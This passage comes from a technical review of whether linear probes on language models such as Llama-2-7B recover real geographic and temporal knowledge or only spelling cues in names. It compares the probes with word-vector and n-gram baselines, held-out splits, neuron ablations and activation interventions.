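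### Three predictors without context

Barenholtz's simplest predictor uses only the starting vector of the name's last token, which Barenholtz calls layer 0 because the model's layers have not yet added anything to it. It therefore predicts the same location for every name ending in "County", whether the county is in Iowa or Kenya.

Another predictor is the average described above. Because the probe is linear, averaging the vectors first gives the same result as scoring each token separately and averaging the scores. For a name with token vectors e₁ to eₘ and probe weights w,

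w · (e₁ + … + eₘ)/m = (w · e₁ + … + w · eₘ)/m.

This is a bag of tokens in which each token contributes its own score for latitude, longitude or date, regardless of its neighbours.

The remaining predictor averages static word embeddings from outside the language model. The GloVe embeddings were trained on 6 billion tokens of Wikipedia and news text, and the Word2Vec embeddings on about 100 billion tokens of Google News. Both represent each word with 300 numbers.

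The table gives each predictor's R² on the same held-out items, 6,690 places and 7,316 people. The last two rows are for probes on the activations of Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B at their best layers, which Barenholtz chose using part of the training data.

| Predictor | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, Pythia-2.8B | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Last token, Llama-2-7B | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
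| Average of all tokens, Pythia-2.8B | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Average of all tokens, Llama-2-7B | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Average of words, GloVe | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Average of words, Word2Vec | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Best layer, Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Best layer, Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

For places, the last token alone predicts location almost as well as the average of all the tokens. That token is often the end of a local name, such as "grad", or a generic word that is common in only some countries. A Llama-2-7B probe has 4,096 weights for each coordinate, enough to learn something close to a separate average location for many of the common endings. Averaging adds the earlier tokens, including "Iowa" in "Iowa's Dallas County", but gives each one less weight.

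For people, the last token does much worse than the average over all tokens. It is usually a piece of a surname, and much of the evidence about a date comes earlier, in a first name or the "of" in "Blanche of Castile".

The probes on the best layers score far higher than any of these predictors. With the average of Llama-2-7B's own token vectors as the floor, the recovered share is 0.74 for latitude, 0.70 for longitude and 0.54 for year of death. Garg calculated similar shares from character n-grams, 0.70 for places and 0.46 for historical figures. The model's layers therefore add much information that pooling the tokens does not provide.

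The larger size of the activations doesn't explain the gap either. When Barenholtz compressed Llama-2-7B's activations to 300 numbers per name, the same as GloVe, the probe still scored 0.86 for latitude, 0.87 for longitude and 0.76 for year of death.

### How token and word vectors differ from counts

A table of n-gram counts contains only information from the string. Token and word vectors also contain associations learned from their training text, and some of those associations are knowledge about the world.

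Suppose the training names include Krakow but not Wroclaw. A regression on word counts has no weight for "Wroclaw", so it predicts the dataset average. In GloVe, the two words are likely to have similar vectors, because both occur near words such as "Poland" and "Polish". A probe that has learned to put Krakow in Poland will therefore put Wroclaw nearby, although neither the spelling nor the training coordinates contain that information.

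Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically how coordinates and dates can get into such vectors. Methods like Word2Vec learn, to a good approximation, from one quantity for each pair of words i and j:

log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ)).

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the two words occur near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. The quantity is positive for words that occur together more often than they would by chance.

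Karkada and colleagues assume that, for words denoting years, this quantity depends only on how far apart the years are, so that "1850" occurs near "1851" more often than near "1900". They prove that the main directions in which the vectors differ then follow waves along the timeline. The longest wave rises over most of the range, so a linear probe can read a rough date from it, and shorter waves add detail. The same reasoning applies to places if nearby ones are mentioned together more often than distant ones. Karkada and colleagues also confirm that linear probes can recover years from word embeddings.

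These patterns don't depend only on text that mentions two places or two dates together. When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, the vectors for the months still formed a circle in calendar order. Many other words vary with the time of year, and their associations with the months were enough to preserve the order.

To find words that carry this kind of indirect information about places, Barenholtz measured how similar the GloVe vectors of about 16,000 common words were to those of 33,500 place names, and checked whether each word's similarity changed with latitude or longitude. Places further east had vectors more similar to those of British spellings, such as "learnt" and "organising", and places further west had vectors more similar to those of words associated with American universities and cities, such as "ucla" and "anaheim". The strongest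 correlations between similarity and latitude or longitude reached 0.45.

Country names matter more than most other words, but they account for only part of the signal. When Barenholtz removed the directions in GloVe's vectors that best distinguish 68 words for countries, the R² for latitude fell by 0.095 from 0.47. Doing the same for matched sets of random words lowered it by 0.032 on average.

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) had already found that static vectors could compete with language models at predicting the coordinates of 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 people. Compared with probes trained on shuffled coordinates, linear probes reduced the average error in kilometres by 50% for Word2Vec, 36% for GPT-2, and 45% and 56% for the small and large versions of BERT. Those language models were far smaller than Llama-2, and the typical errors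 were in the thousands of kilometres.

Liétard and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between cities' vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. In Word2Vec, it averaged 0.51 for cities in the same country and 0.24 for cities in different countries. Static vectors therefore contain information about which country a city is in, even though their training used no country labels.

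Word averages are therefore an easy baseline to compute, but they test more than the text in the name. A probe that only matches GloVe may still be using real knowledge about places, of a kind that word associations can supply.

### Comparison with character n-grams

Despite this extra information, word averages do no better than the n-gram floors of 0.61 for world places and 0.60 for historical figures. Averaged over latitude and longitude, GloVe scores 0.50, Word2Vec 0.56 and fastText 0.59. FastText, a related method that learns from parts of words as well as whole words, also scores highest of the three for year of death, at 0.57.

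Rare names are probably one reason. The name of an obscure Polish village may be missing from GloVe but still contain letter combinations that occur in hundreds of other Polish names. A word vector also mixes all the uses of a word. The vector for "Lincoln" reflects the president, the car, the English city and the capital of Nebraska, and averaging it with the vectors for the other words in a name does little to separate these uses.

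The comparison is only approximate, because Garg and Barenholtz used different predictors and scored different items:

- Garg chose the best of four predictors, some of them nonlinear, while Barenholtz used only ridge regression. This could favour the n-grams.
- Garg scored every test name, while Barenholtz scored each set of word vectors only on the names it covered. GloVe had at least one word for 98% of the historical figures but only 85% of the places.

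Leaving out the names missing from GloVe could make the word averages look considerably better than they are, if those names are harder to predict. Barenholtz compared items with and without their own vector in a set of word vectors trained on Wikipedia. For every predictor tested, R² was 0.13 to 0.28 lower on the items without one. Fitting both kinds of baseline to the same names with the same regression would show which is stronger.

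### Country and century explain most of the variance

A predictor can score well on these datasets without distinguishing between places in the same country or people from the same century. To see how well, we can divide the total variation into differences between group averages and differences within groups. The share that lies between groups is

η² = (sum over all items of the squared distance from their group's mean to the overall mean) / (sum over all items of the squared distance from their own value to the overall mean).

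Barenholtz found that η² for countries is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. For centuries, it is 0.996 for year of death.

The value for centuries follows largely from the timeline's length. If deaths are spread evenly over a century, their standard deviation is 100/√12, or about 29 years, compared with roughly 450 years for the whole dataset. Differences within centuries therefore account for about (29/450)², or 0.004, of the variance, which leaves 0.996 for differences between centuries. Even three eras, divided at AD 500 and 1400, explain 80% of the variance, compared with 50% for GloVe.

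The country-average predictor from earlier sections, which Barenholtz calls a country-mean oracle, supports the same point for places. Its R² is so high that knowing exactly where every place lies within its country could add only another 0.03 or 0.04.

A predictor can have a high R² for latitude and still get the order of cities within each country wrong. Take two Norwegian cities, Tromsø (70°N) and Oslo (60°N), and two Spanish ones, Bilbao (43°N) and Málaga (37°N). A predictor that uses only the country would give 65 for both Norwegian cities and 40 for both Spanish ones. Its squared errors add up to 68, compared with 693 for always guessing the overall mean of 52.5, so its R² is 0.90. Another predictor might reverse the order in both countries, with Oslo at 67 and Tromsø at 63, and Málaga at 41 and Bilbao at 39, and its R² would still be 0.81.

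Spelling often reveals a name's language or period, so an n-gram baseline with an R² of about 0.6 may be doing little more than sorting names into these groups, with many mistakes.

### How well the predictors order places within a country

Barenholtz measured within-group order by subtracting each country's average from both the predictions and the true coordinates, then calculating the correlation r between the remainders. An r of 0 means the predictions have no linear relationship with how far north or east a place is within its country. The same calculation with centuries tests whether the predictions distinguish earlier deaths from later ones in the same century.

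| Predictor | Latitude within countries | Longitude within countries | Year of death within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, Pythia-2.8B | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Last token, Llama-2-7B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average of all tokens, Pythia-2.8B | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Average of all tokens, Llama-2-7B | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Average of words, GloVe | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average of words, Word2Vec | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
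| Best layer, Pythia-2.8B | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Best layer, Llama-2-7B | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

The country-mean oracle has no row because it predicts the same point for every place in a country. Within continents, it reaches 0.92 for latitude and 0.82 for longitude, compared with 0.80 and 0.50 for Llama-2-7B and only 0.33 and 0.14 for GloVe. Much of the apparent detail within each continent could therefore come from knowing which country a place is in.

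Llama-2-7B orders places within countries better than the baselines, and the advantage is statistically reliable, but it adds almost nothing to the headline score. A correlation of 0.35 can account for at most about 12% of the variation in latitude within countries, and that variation is only 4% of the total, so ordering places within countries can add at most about 0.005 to R².

The probe's overall score improves when all places in a country get the same prediction. Barenholtz replaced each of the Llama-2-7B probe's predictions with the average prediction for that place's true country, and R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Doing the same with centuries raised R² for year of death from 0.78 to 0.94. Most of the spread among predictions for a single country or century is error, partly because the probe assigned some places and people to the wrong group.

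No one appears to have reported within-group order for an n-gram baseline. Garg gives only the overall R², so we don't know whether the n-grams would do better than the 0.05 to 0.11 that Barenholtz's simple predictors reach within countries. They might, since the "tre" in Breton names and the "Iowa" in "Iowa's Dallas County" both indicate a region within a country. However, Llama-2's averaged tokens also include state names, and they reach only 0.10 for latitude and 0.08 for longitude. The calculation for Garg's baseline would require only its predictions and each place's country, with no refitting.

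### What remains after removing country and century

The low within-country correlations understate how much information Llama-2's activations contain about location within a country. Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear map could predict from each place's country, then trained a new probe on the rest. Overall R² fell to 0.01 or less, as expected if country accounted for nearly all of the original R². But the within-country correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. The original probe's weights probably served mainly to separate countries, because that reduces squared error most. With country information removed, the new probe could use finer differences between places in the same country.

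For historical figures, the same procedure raised the within-century correlation only from 0.12 to 0.13. Llama-2-7B's activations thus contain a moderate amount of linearly readable information about where places lie within a country, but very little about when people died within a century.

Static word vectors also contain some of this finer information. After Barenholtz removed the part of the remaining activations that those vectors could predict, the correlations fell to 0.46 for latitude, 0.39 for longitude and 0.03 for year of death. Removing the same amount of variance along random directions lowered them by at most 0.01. Adding the static vectors to Llama-2-7B's full activations left R² unchanged to two decimal places, so the vectors contained almost nothing a linear probe could use that the activations lacked.

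Barenholtz also tested the probes on unfamiliar groups by leaving one of five continents out of training at a time. Every predictor did worse than guessing the mean of the places it was tested on. Llama-2-7B had an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both under a random split. GloVe's scores were −0.52 and −0.89. This is a severe test for any regression. Without the Americas, for instance, the training data include almost no places at far western longitudes, so the probe has to extrapolate well beyond its training range.

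Leaving whole periods out of the training data separated the language models from the word averages more clearly. Barenholtz predicted each of the five groups of historical figures described earlier from the other four. Llama-2-7B reached an R² of 0.19 and Pythia-2.8B 0.11, while GloVe scored −0.11 and Word2Vec −0.16. The language models' activations must therefore support some generalisation across periods that word averages don't, though it is weak compared with the 0.78 Llama-2-7B reaches when trained on every period.

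### Vectors for a known person or place

Static vectors score much higher when each one represents a particular entity instead of a word. Barenholtz used vectors learned from Wikipedia for individual places and people, which reached an R² of 0.79 for both coordinates and 0.80 for year of death on the items they covered. This test goes beyond a surface baseline, because someone has already determined which Lincoln a name refers to, and the vector adds associations from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the datasets' places.

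## Does a high baseline show that the model only reads the spelling?

For world places, character n-grams explain 61% of the variance in location, and a probe on Llama-2-7B explains 88%. These scores come from two separate predictors, so subtracting them doesn't show that 61 of the probe's 88 points come from spelling and the other 27 from knowledge stored in the model. The n-gram score measures how well a regression can predict location from spelling, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at its activations.

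A predictor that looked up every name in a perfect atlas would score 1. The n-gram baseline would still score 0.61 on the same names, because "-grad" is common in eastern Europe. That would not mean that 61% of the atlas predictor's accuracy came from spelling.

A regression on the n-grams and the activations together would show how much variance they explain in common:

shared variance = R² (n-grams) + R² (activations) − R² (both together).

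With ideal predictors, the combined R² lies between the better single score, 0.88, and 1. The shared variance is therefore between 0.49 (0.61 + 0.88 − 1) and 0.61. This overlap is large, but it doesn't show that the model reads only the spelling, because the n-grams and the atlas would share the full 0.61. The model may also have learned about the places that are easy to locate from their spelling, in which case the two predictors succeed for different reasons.

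### What the floor measures

The activation at the end of a name is the result of a fixed calculation on the string. If two buildings are both called "City Hall", they get the same activation, so no probe can tell them apart. More generally, if S is the string, H the activation and T the location,

I(T; H) ≤ I(T; S),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Garg cites this rule, the data-processing inequality. Strictly speaking, then, the activations can't contain any information about a location that the string lacks.

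But as the Fenway Park example showed, a predictor can use that information only if it has learned where the place is. The n-gram regression learns from about 30,000 names with coordinates, while Llama-2 learned from about 2 trillion tokens of text before anyone trained a probe on it.

The baseline score therefore measures what a regression can learn about place names from those 30,000 examples. It would probably be higher with three million examples, and close to 1 with a complete gazetteer, even though Llama-2 would be unchanged. Garg's statement that the probes recover information "beyond the names" has to mean information beyond what the baseline could learn from its training set.

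### How a probe can beat the floor through spelling

The difference in training data also weakens the opposite inference, that a probe score above the baseline shows the model has learned about the place itself. Suppose Llama-2's training text never mentions a certain Polish village whose name ends in "-owice", but mentions hundreds of others with that ending, mostly in southern Poland. The activation for the unknown village could then indicate southern Poland. If the baseline's training set contains only three such names, its prediction will be much vaguer. The probe would then beat the baseline only because the model had learned more about spelling.

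The nationality experiments described earlier raise the same problem. Inoshita attributes GPT-4.1-mini's lead over the n-gram classifier to world knowledge, but the language model was also trained on far more names than the classifier.

The method in *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. It prompts a language model to list up to four real people with the same name as the input or a very similar one, such as the politician Kakuei Tanaka for the surname Tanaka, using one prompt for politicians, scientists and similar figures and another for athletes and entertainers. It then predicts the most common nationality among these people, and was right for 81.7% of names across 99 nationalities.

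This method uses real knowledge, but often about other people with similarly spelled names. It may also use facts about the named person, since the test names come from Wikipedia. A probe on historical figures could benefit from both, with no sharp line between a spelling cue and a stored fact.

### Do language models guess from names?

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, showed that BERT often answered factual questions with whatever a name suggested. BERT correctly answered that the actor Jean Marais spoke French, but answered that Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-looking name, spoke Italian. They point out that the second answer makes the first much less impressive. BERT also gave Albanian as the native language of Orane Demazis and English as that of Annick Alane, both French-speaking actors.

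To measure the effect, Poerner and colleagues took LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions about facts, and deleted the questions with helpful names in two steps:

- They removed questions whose answer appeared in the name, such as who makes the Apple Watch. This affected 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers.
- They asked BERT which language, city or country each part of a person's name was common in. If the right answer was among its top three guesses for either part, they deleted the question. This removed 58% of the questions about native languages.

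The smaller version of BERT correctly answered 29.2% of the original questions, 22.3% of those left after the first step and 20.2% of those left after the second. Poerner and colleagues also replaced each name with a single vector for the person or thing, learned from Wikipedia, so that BERT received no spelling. With these vectors, it scored 29.1%, 29.2% and 28.2%. The remaining questions were therefore harder for a model that relied on the names, but not much harder in general.

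Most of BERT's loss, 6.9 of the 9 points, came from removing questions whose answers appeared in the name as explicit markers, like "Iowa's" in a place name. The subtler filter lowered the score by only 2.1 points, although it applied to just seven kinds of question. BERT may also have learned that Marais spoke French, so deleting the question about him doesn't prove that it was guessing. The informative cases are those like Ceccaldi, where the name suggests the wrong answer.

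Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, tested GPT-2 XL and two of the Llama-2 models that Gurnee and Tegmark probed. They asked questions about invented people, such as where each was born, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. They counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the question. Llama-2-7B produced 8,414 usable examples of confident answers. Some of these reflect the wording of the question instead of the name, because "was born in" alone can make "London" likely.

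Saynova and colleagues also examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL gets right, which other researchers had used to study how models recall facts. They judged that the model had probably produced 510 of these answers from cues such as the form of the name, so a correct answer about a real person can easily be a guess.

The calculations inside the models differed too. Saynova and colleagues used causal tracing, in which a researcher scrambles the model's vectors for a name, restores them one position and layer at a time, and checks which restoration brings back the answer. The middle layers at the last token of the name mattered most for recalled facts, while the late layers at the last token of the prompt mattered most for guesses.

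The space and time probes read the last token of the name 60% of the way through the layers, which is closer to where the models recalled facts. This is weak evidence that the probes pick up knowledge rather than guesses. But the probing inputs contain only a name, so the last token of the name is also the last token of the prompt, which makes the two locations harder to distinguish than in a full question.

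Newer models answer more accurately about well-known people, but they also report recognising people who don't exist. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), models correctly gave the gender and age of public figures more than 97% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna also reported recognising a specific person for 14–20% of invented names.

Names seem to matter much less when the surrounding text provides better evidence. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on questions in which the context leads to the fact. Replacing English names with Arabic, Japanese, Korean or Chinese ones usually changed accuracy by about one percentage point. The probing datasets offer no such context, so guessing from names is most useful there.

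### Leaving out countries, boroughs and centuries

Gurnee and Tegmark ran several checks on their probes, mainly to test whether a probe had learned the layout of the world from its own training data. Some of these checks also block surface cues.

In the most direct check, Gurnee and Tegmark trained a probe without any items from one group, such as a country, and then tested it on that group. They scored the results by proximity error. If a test set has 1,000 places, and 71 of the predicted positions are closer to the real Volgograd than the prediction for Volgograd is, the error for Volgograd is 0.071. Random predictions have an average error of 0.5. Gurnee and Tegmark preferred this measure to kilometres because a 500 km error matters far more on the crowded East Coast of the United States than in Siberia.

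The table gives the average error when the probe's training data included the group and when they didn't.

| Dataset | Group left out | Llama-2-7B: included / left out | Llama-2-70B: included / left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | country | 0.071 / 0.170 | 0.071 / 0.164 |
| US places | state | 0.144 / 0.192 | 0.121 / 0.188 |
| New York City places | borough | 0.331 / 0.473 | 0.262 / 0.433 |
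| Historical figures | century | 0.129 / 0.133 | 0.115 / 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | decade | 0.147 / 0.158 | 0.105 / 0.122 |
| News headlines | year | 0.258 / 0.264 | 0.182 / 0.200 |

Leaving out a group stops a probe from learning where the group's own markers belong. A probe trained without any places in Brooklyn, for example, can't learn the location of names that contain "Brooklyn". The errors for left-out boroughs, 0.43 to 0.47 across the three models, are close to chance. We would expect this if the probes relied on borough names, or if the models represented which borough a place is in but not how the boroughs are arranged, and neither explanation involves a detailed map of the city.

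When whole countries are held out of the training data, the error more than doubles but stays well below chance, so the probe can't depend entirely on cues found in only one country. But different countries share many cues. Training data without Poland still include Czech and Slovak places, whose names share many letter patterns with Polish ones, so an n-gram baseline could place Polish towns in roughly the right part of Europe.

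Leaving a century or a year out of the training data is an even weaker test of surface cues. Names like "Blanche of Castile" also occur in the centuries before and after the missing one, and headlines from 2013 and 2015 may mention Barack Obama as often as those from 2014, so a text-only predictor could interpolate. Garg calculated baselines only for the ordinary split, so we don't know how much of the probes' success on left-out groups n-grams would reproduce.

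Barenholtz sets a harder test by leaving out larger groups. Every predictor failed when a whole continent was left out, but the language models could still date people from a missing period to some extent. For people who died between 1600 and 1814, the median error was 97 years for Llama-2-7B and 183 for GloVe. For those who died by 1150, the errors were 509 and 644 years. The static vectors for known individuals, which had matched Llama-2-7B on the ordinary split, did worst on missing periods, with an R² of −0.27. So Llama-2's activations support some generalisation over time that the static vectors don't.

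On the maps for missing countries, the probes tended to put a country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has its own arrangement of places, while the probe memorises how to convert it into latitude and longitude. They acknowledged that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features could produce the same pattern. A feature for Slavic-looking names would too, since such names occur in many countries.

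### Leaving out a type of item

A probe might also learn separate rules for cities, lakes and railway stations. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out one type at a time, except for the most common types. With Llama-2-7B, the proximity error rose from 0.120 to 0.151 for world places and from 0.313 to 0.367 for New York. The largest increases were for headlines, from 0.199 to 0.289, and for songs, films and books, from 0.224 to 0.305. The probes still ranked the dates of songs, films and books well, so part of that increase may be due to the types having different average dates.

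This check excludes rules such as "anything called a railway station is in Britain", which the probe can't learn if its training data contain no stations. But it leaves most spelling cues in place. "San" appears in the names of cities, rivers and buildings in the same countries, and "Iowa's" can precede any of them.

### Altered text and smaller probes

Gurnee and Tegmark also put a different set of ten random tokens before each name, and the probe's scores fell more than they expected. Before the first layer, the vector at the last token is the same with or without the random tokens, so the drop must come from the model's layers. That suggests the probe depends on how the model processes the whole input. But random tokens would also lower the score of a baseline that counted n-grams in the whole input, because they add n-grams unrelated to the answer.

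Writing the names in all capitals also lowered the scores, though by less. An n-gram baseline that ignores case would score the same, so this is some evidence that the probes use more than the sequence of letters. Gurnee and Tegmark think that capitals make it harder for the early layers to combine several tokens into a familiar name. But capitals also break names into unfamiliar tokens, which could make spelling patterns harder for the model to use.

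A lower score after a change of spelling doesn't prove that the model was guessing, because changing a name can also affect its answers about facts it knows. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) asked about the same facts using alternative names from Wikipedia, and found that changing only the name could determine whether a model answered correctly.

In another check, Gurnee and Tegmark reduced the activations to their largest principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Probes trained on these components had a hundredth to a thousandth as many weights as the original probes. With only a few components, the smaller probes ranked the items fairly well by location or date, although R² rose more slowly as components were added.

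A probe with a few dozen weights can't learn a separate location for each of many common endings, as one with thousands of weights could, so the check counts against an explanation based on many minor cues. But the difference between Spanish-looking and Slavic-looking names is broad. It could well be among the largest components, since the language of a name affects which words are likely to follow.

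### Single neurons and the pinned time neuron

Gurnee and Tegmark searched for individual neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's. Some of these neurons tracked location or date across all types of item. One time neuron in Llama-2-7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of creative works. Nobody had trained these neurons on coordinates or dates, so the probes' training can't have created the pattern. The neurons could still respond partly to the form of a name.

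To find out what the neurons do, Gurnee and Tegmark set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded where Llama-2-7B's predictions of Wikipedia text got worse. Zeroing one space neuron raised the loss for the word "Europe" by 1.97 in a sentence about Mount Etna being one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability of "Europe" fell to about a seventh of its original value. Zeroing another space neuron worsened predictions of the codes for tropical climates. These examples come from the ten worst for each neuron, so they don't indicate the average effect.

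Gurnee and Tegmark held the time neuron at various values for every token of a prompt that named a work and its creator and ended with "was written in 19". They plotted nine other neurons from the same layer for comparison. Changing the time neuron's value changed the predicted decade, so this neuron can influence the model's answers about dates. The experiment covers only three famous works and doesn't show what normally sets the neuron's value for an obscure one.

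In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024), Heinzerling and Inui found a similar effect for birth years. When they shifted a model's activations along a direction associated with birth year, the model gave an earlier or later birth year for a person, depending on the sign and size of the shift.

### Moving a city's activation

Chen and colleagues intervened on whole activations. They trained a classifier to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer, and then changed the city's activation in an earlier layer according to the rule

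hₜ₊₁ = hₜ − ∂L/∂hₜ.

Here hₜ is the activation after t steps, and L is the error of the probe's predicted location. Each step moves the activation in the direction that most reduces this error. The classifier became more accurate as the activations moved towards the true locations and less accurate as they moved away, while random noise did not change its accuracy.

In a more demanding test, GPT-Neo had to complete a sentence saying which country a city is in. Accuracy rose by only 0.18 percentage points after 80 steps towards the true location, but fell by almost 50 points, to nearly zero, after 80 steps away from it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best performance, so better location information could hardly help.

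Another reason for the imbalance is that steps towards the truth shrink as the probe's error approaches zero, while steps away from it have no such limit and, with squared error, keep growing. Steps away may leave the activation unlike anything the model normally produces, which could ruin its answers whatever the direction represents. A random change of the same size would test this, but Chen and colleagues report a random control only for the country classifier.

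They also moved Tokyo's activation towards Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan, China and South Korea, but not by enough to change its answer. General damage would not easily explain this pattern, so it is better evidence than the collapse in accuracy.

These interventions can show that the model uses the information a probe reads, but we need a separate test to show whether that information came from spelling. Suppose "São" at the start of a city's name shifts the activation in a direction that makes the model more likely to answer "Brazil". Moving another city's activation in that direction would have the same effect, even if the model had never learned where either city is.

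### World model or text associations?

Gurnee and Tegmark see the probes, the generalisation tests and the neurons together as evidence of basic ingredients of a world model. They conjecture that the model has reference points at several scales, from continents down to neighbourhoods, that it represents each place as a combination of the nearest points, and that this supports a fuller causal model. Chen and colleagues go further and conclude from their interventions that language models learn and use an internal model of space.

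Barenholtz argues that successful probes can't show that language models have world models, because word associations would also give neighbouring places similar activations. Barenholtz doesn't claim that the models lack them. When Barenholtz removed the part of Llama-2-7B's activations that static word vectors could predict, R² for places fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variance at random had almost no effect. But this test has the same limitation as comparing a probe with n-grams. The static vectors and the activations both contain information about a place's country, so their overlap doesn't show whether the model represents anything more.

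The static vectors for known places are a stronger argument for associations, because they match Pythia-2.8B's R² of about 0.79. But their median error was 2,448 km, compared with 1,192 km for Pythia and 758 km for Llama-2-7B. The language models therefore locate the typical place much more precisely, even though the static vectors have the advantage of being already matched to the place each name refers to.

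Marcus is more sceptical and argues that a correlation with location is no substitute for a map that can support new inferences. He pointed out that the probe places some cities in the Atlantic, but this is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because the regression itself can cause such errors. If an activation leaves it unclear whether "Boston" is in Massachusetts or Lincolnshire, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is somewhere in the ocean between them, even though Llama-2 might correctly say that Boston is on land.

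Marcus also reports an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis that the map treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees with unconnected ends. But the researchers chose that scale for the probe. When Chen and colleagues instead trained probes to minimise distance on a sphere, GPT-Neo's predicted countries formed clearer and better-separated shapes.

Garg draws a different conclusion for each dataset. For world and US places, the n-grams alone reach half to two-thirds of the probes' R², but the probes also explain most of the variance that the n-grams leave unexplained. The New York scores could come from either a map of the city or borough names and numbers. The results for dates vary with the dataset and model size. These conclusions seem the most reasonable summary of the scores, but the probes' advantage over the n-grams could still come from better knowledge of spelling,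 word associations or a map.

### Which observations would separate the explanations?

Places with misleading names can help test whether a model knows more than spelling patterns. Carnac's name suggests a town in south-west France, but it is in Brittany. If a probe puts it there, the usual pattern of "-ac" names can't explain the result, however well the model knows that pattern. The model could have a map of places, or it could have only word associations, since texts about Carnac also mention Brittany.

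Barenholtz proposes separating associations from a map by using items whose described location or date differs from what the surrounding words suggest. A text might describe a Brazilian town founded by settlers from Alabama, with churches, streets and festivals that all have names from the American South. An average of the word vectors would probably put the town too close to Alabama. A model that combined the description with a map should put it in Brazil. Larger models could also be tested on missing continents, because the largest in Barenholtz's comparison has only 7 billion parameters.

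Davis suggested a test of whether the model uses the decoded positions. A researcher would take a city that the probe misplaces in the Atlantic and ask the model for the distance between that city and a correctly placed one. If the model used the position that the probe reads, its answer should contain a similar error. Marcus reports that Davis would bet "very long odds" against this. A correct distance would suggest that the model used something else, such as a memorised fact or a part of the activation that the probe doesn't read.

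The outcome may depend on the model's size and on how it answers. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) asked models to compare things by numerical properties, such as the lengths of two rivers. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters often contradicted the numbers they themselves gave. The rivers' popularity, their order in the question and the words that occurred near each name predicted these models' choices better than those numbers did. Models with 32 billion parameters relied more on their own numbers when these were reliable, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made models of every size use the numbers more. A small model could therefore fail Davis's test even if its activations contained a good map.

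## How can a test stop names from giving the answer away?

A researcher can remove clues from the names, choose test names for which the clues don't help, or leave the data unchanged and measure how much each kind of clue helps. Most of these remedies also make the test harder for a model that has learned the answer.

### Deleting the markers

The simplest remedy is to delete state names, borough names and years and run the model again on the shortened strings. This removes explicit markers but not the cues in the spelling of the other words. It also makes some names ambiguous. "Iowa's Dallas County" becomes "Dallas County", and five American states have one. No probe could tell these counties apart, as with the buildings called "City Hall", so the researcher would have to drop such names or accept a lower limit on the probe's accuracy.

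Deleting words can also lower a probe's score for reasons unrelated to the clue. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes did worse when random tokens preceded the names, so unusual input alone may lower a score. As a control, the researcher could delete an unrelated word from the same strings and see how much the score falls.

A test can replace the whole name with a placeholder, which keeps the sentence intact. *Georeferencing Non-Gazetteered Place Names using Biological Specimen Records* (2026) gave GPT-5.1 descriptions of where biologists had collected specimens, together with the coordinates, and asked it to estimate the location of a place mentioned in the descriptions. The paper replaced the place's name with "Kolombo" so that the model couldn't use what it already knew. This tests reasoning from descriptions, so it can't replace a probe of what a model knows about a name. The choice of placeholder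 also matters, since "Kolombo" looks a lot like Colombo in Sri Lanka.

Removing the obvious words achieves little if the remaining words carry the same information. Barenholtz used static word vectors to sort written comments into 27 emotion categories, with an average AUC of 0.79 to 0.82. (AUC is the probability that a random comment with the emotion scores higher than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.) After Barenholtz removed every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym, the average was still 0.78 to 0.81.

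Deleting years from headlines would probably have a larger effect, because headlines contain few other words, but the names of officeholders and events would remain.

### Keeping shared words out of the test

Another remedy is to split the data so that no distinctive word or ending occurs in both the training and test names. A predictor then can't learn from Kaliningrad where names ending in "-grad" are found and apply that to Volgograd.

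A researcher could build such a split by linking all names that share a distinctive word or ending and keeping each linked group on one side. But the links form chains that soon join most of the dataset into one group. "Iowa's Dallas County" shares "Dallas" with "Texas's Dallas County", which shares "Texas" with hundreds of other names. To prevent this, the researcher has to ignore common words such as "County" and drop some of the names that connect groups. This doesn't work for short n-grams, because too many names contain "an" or "er". The split can therefore stop shared words and long endings from giving the answer away, but not a language's general spelling patterns.

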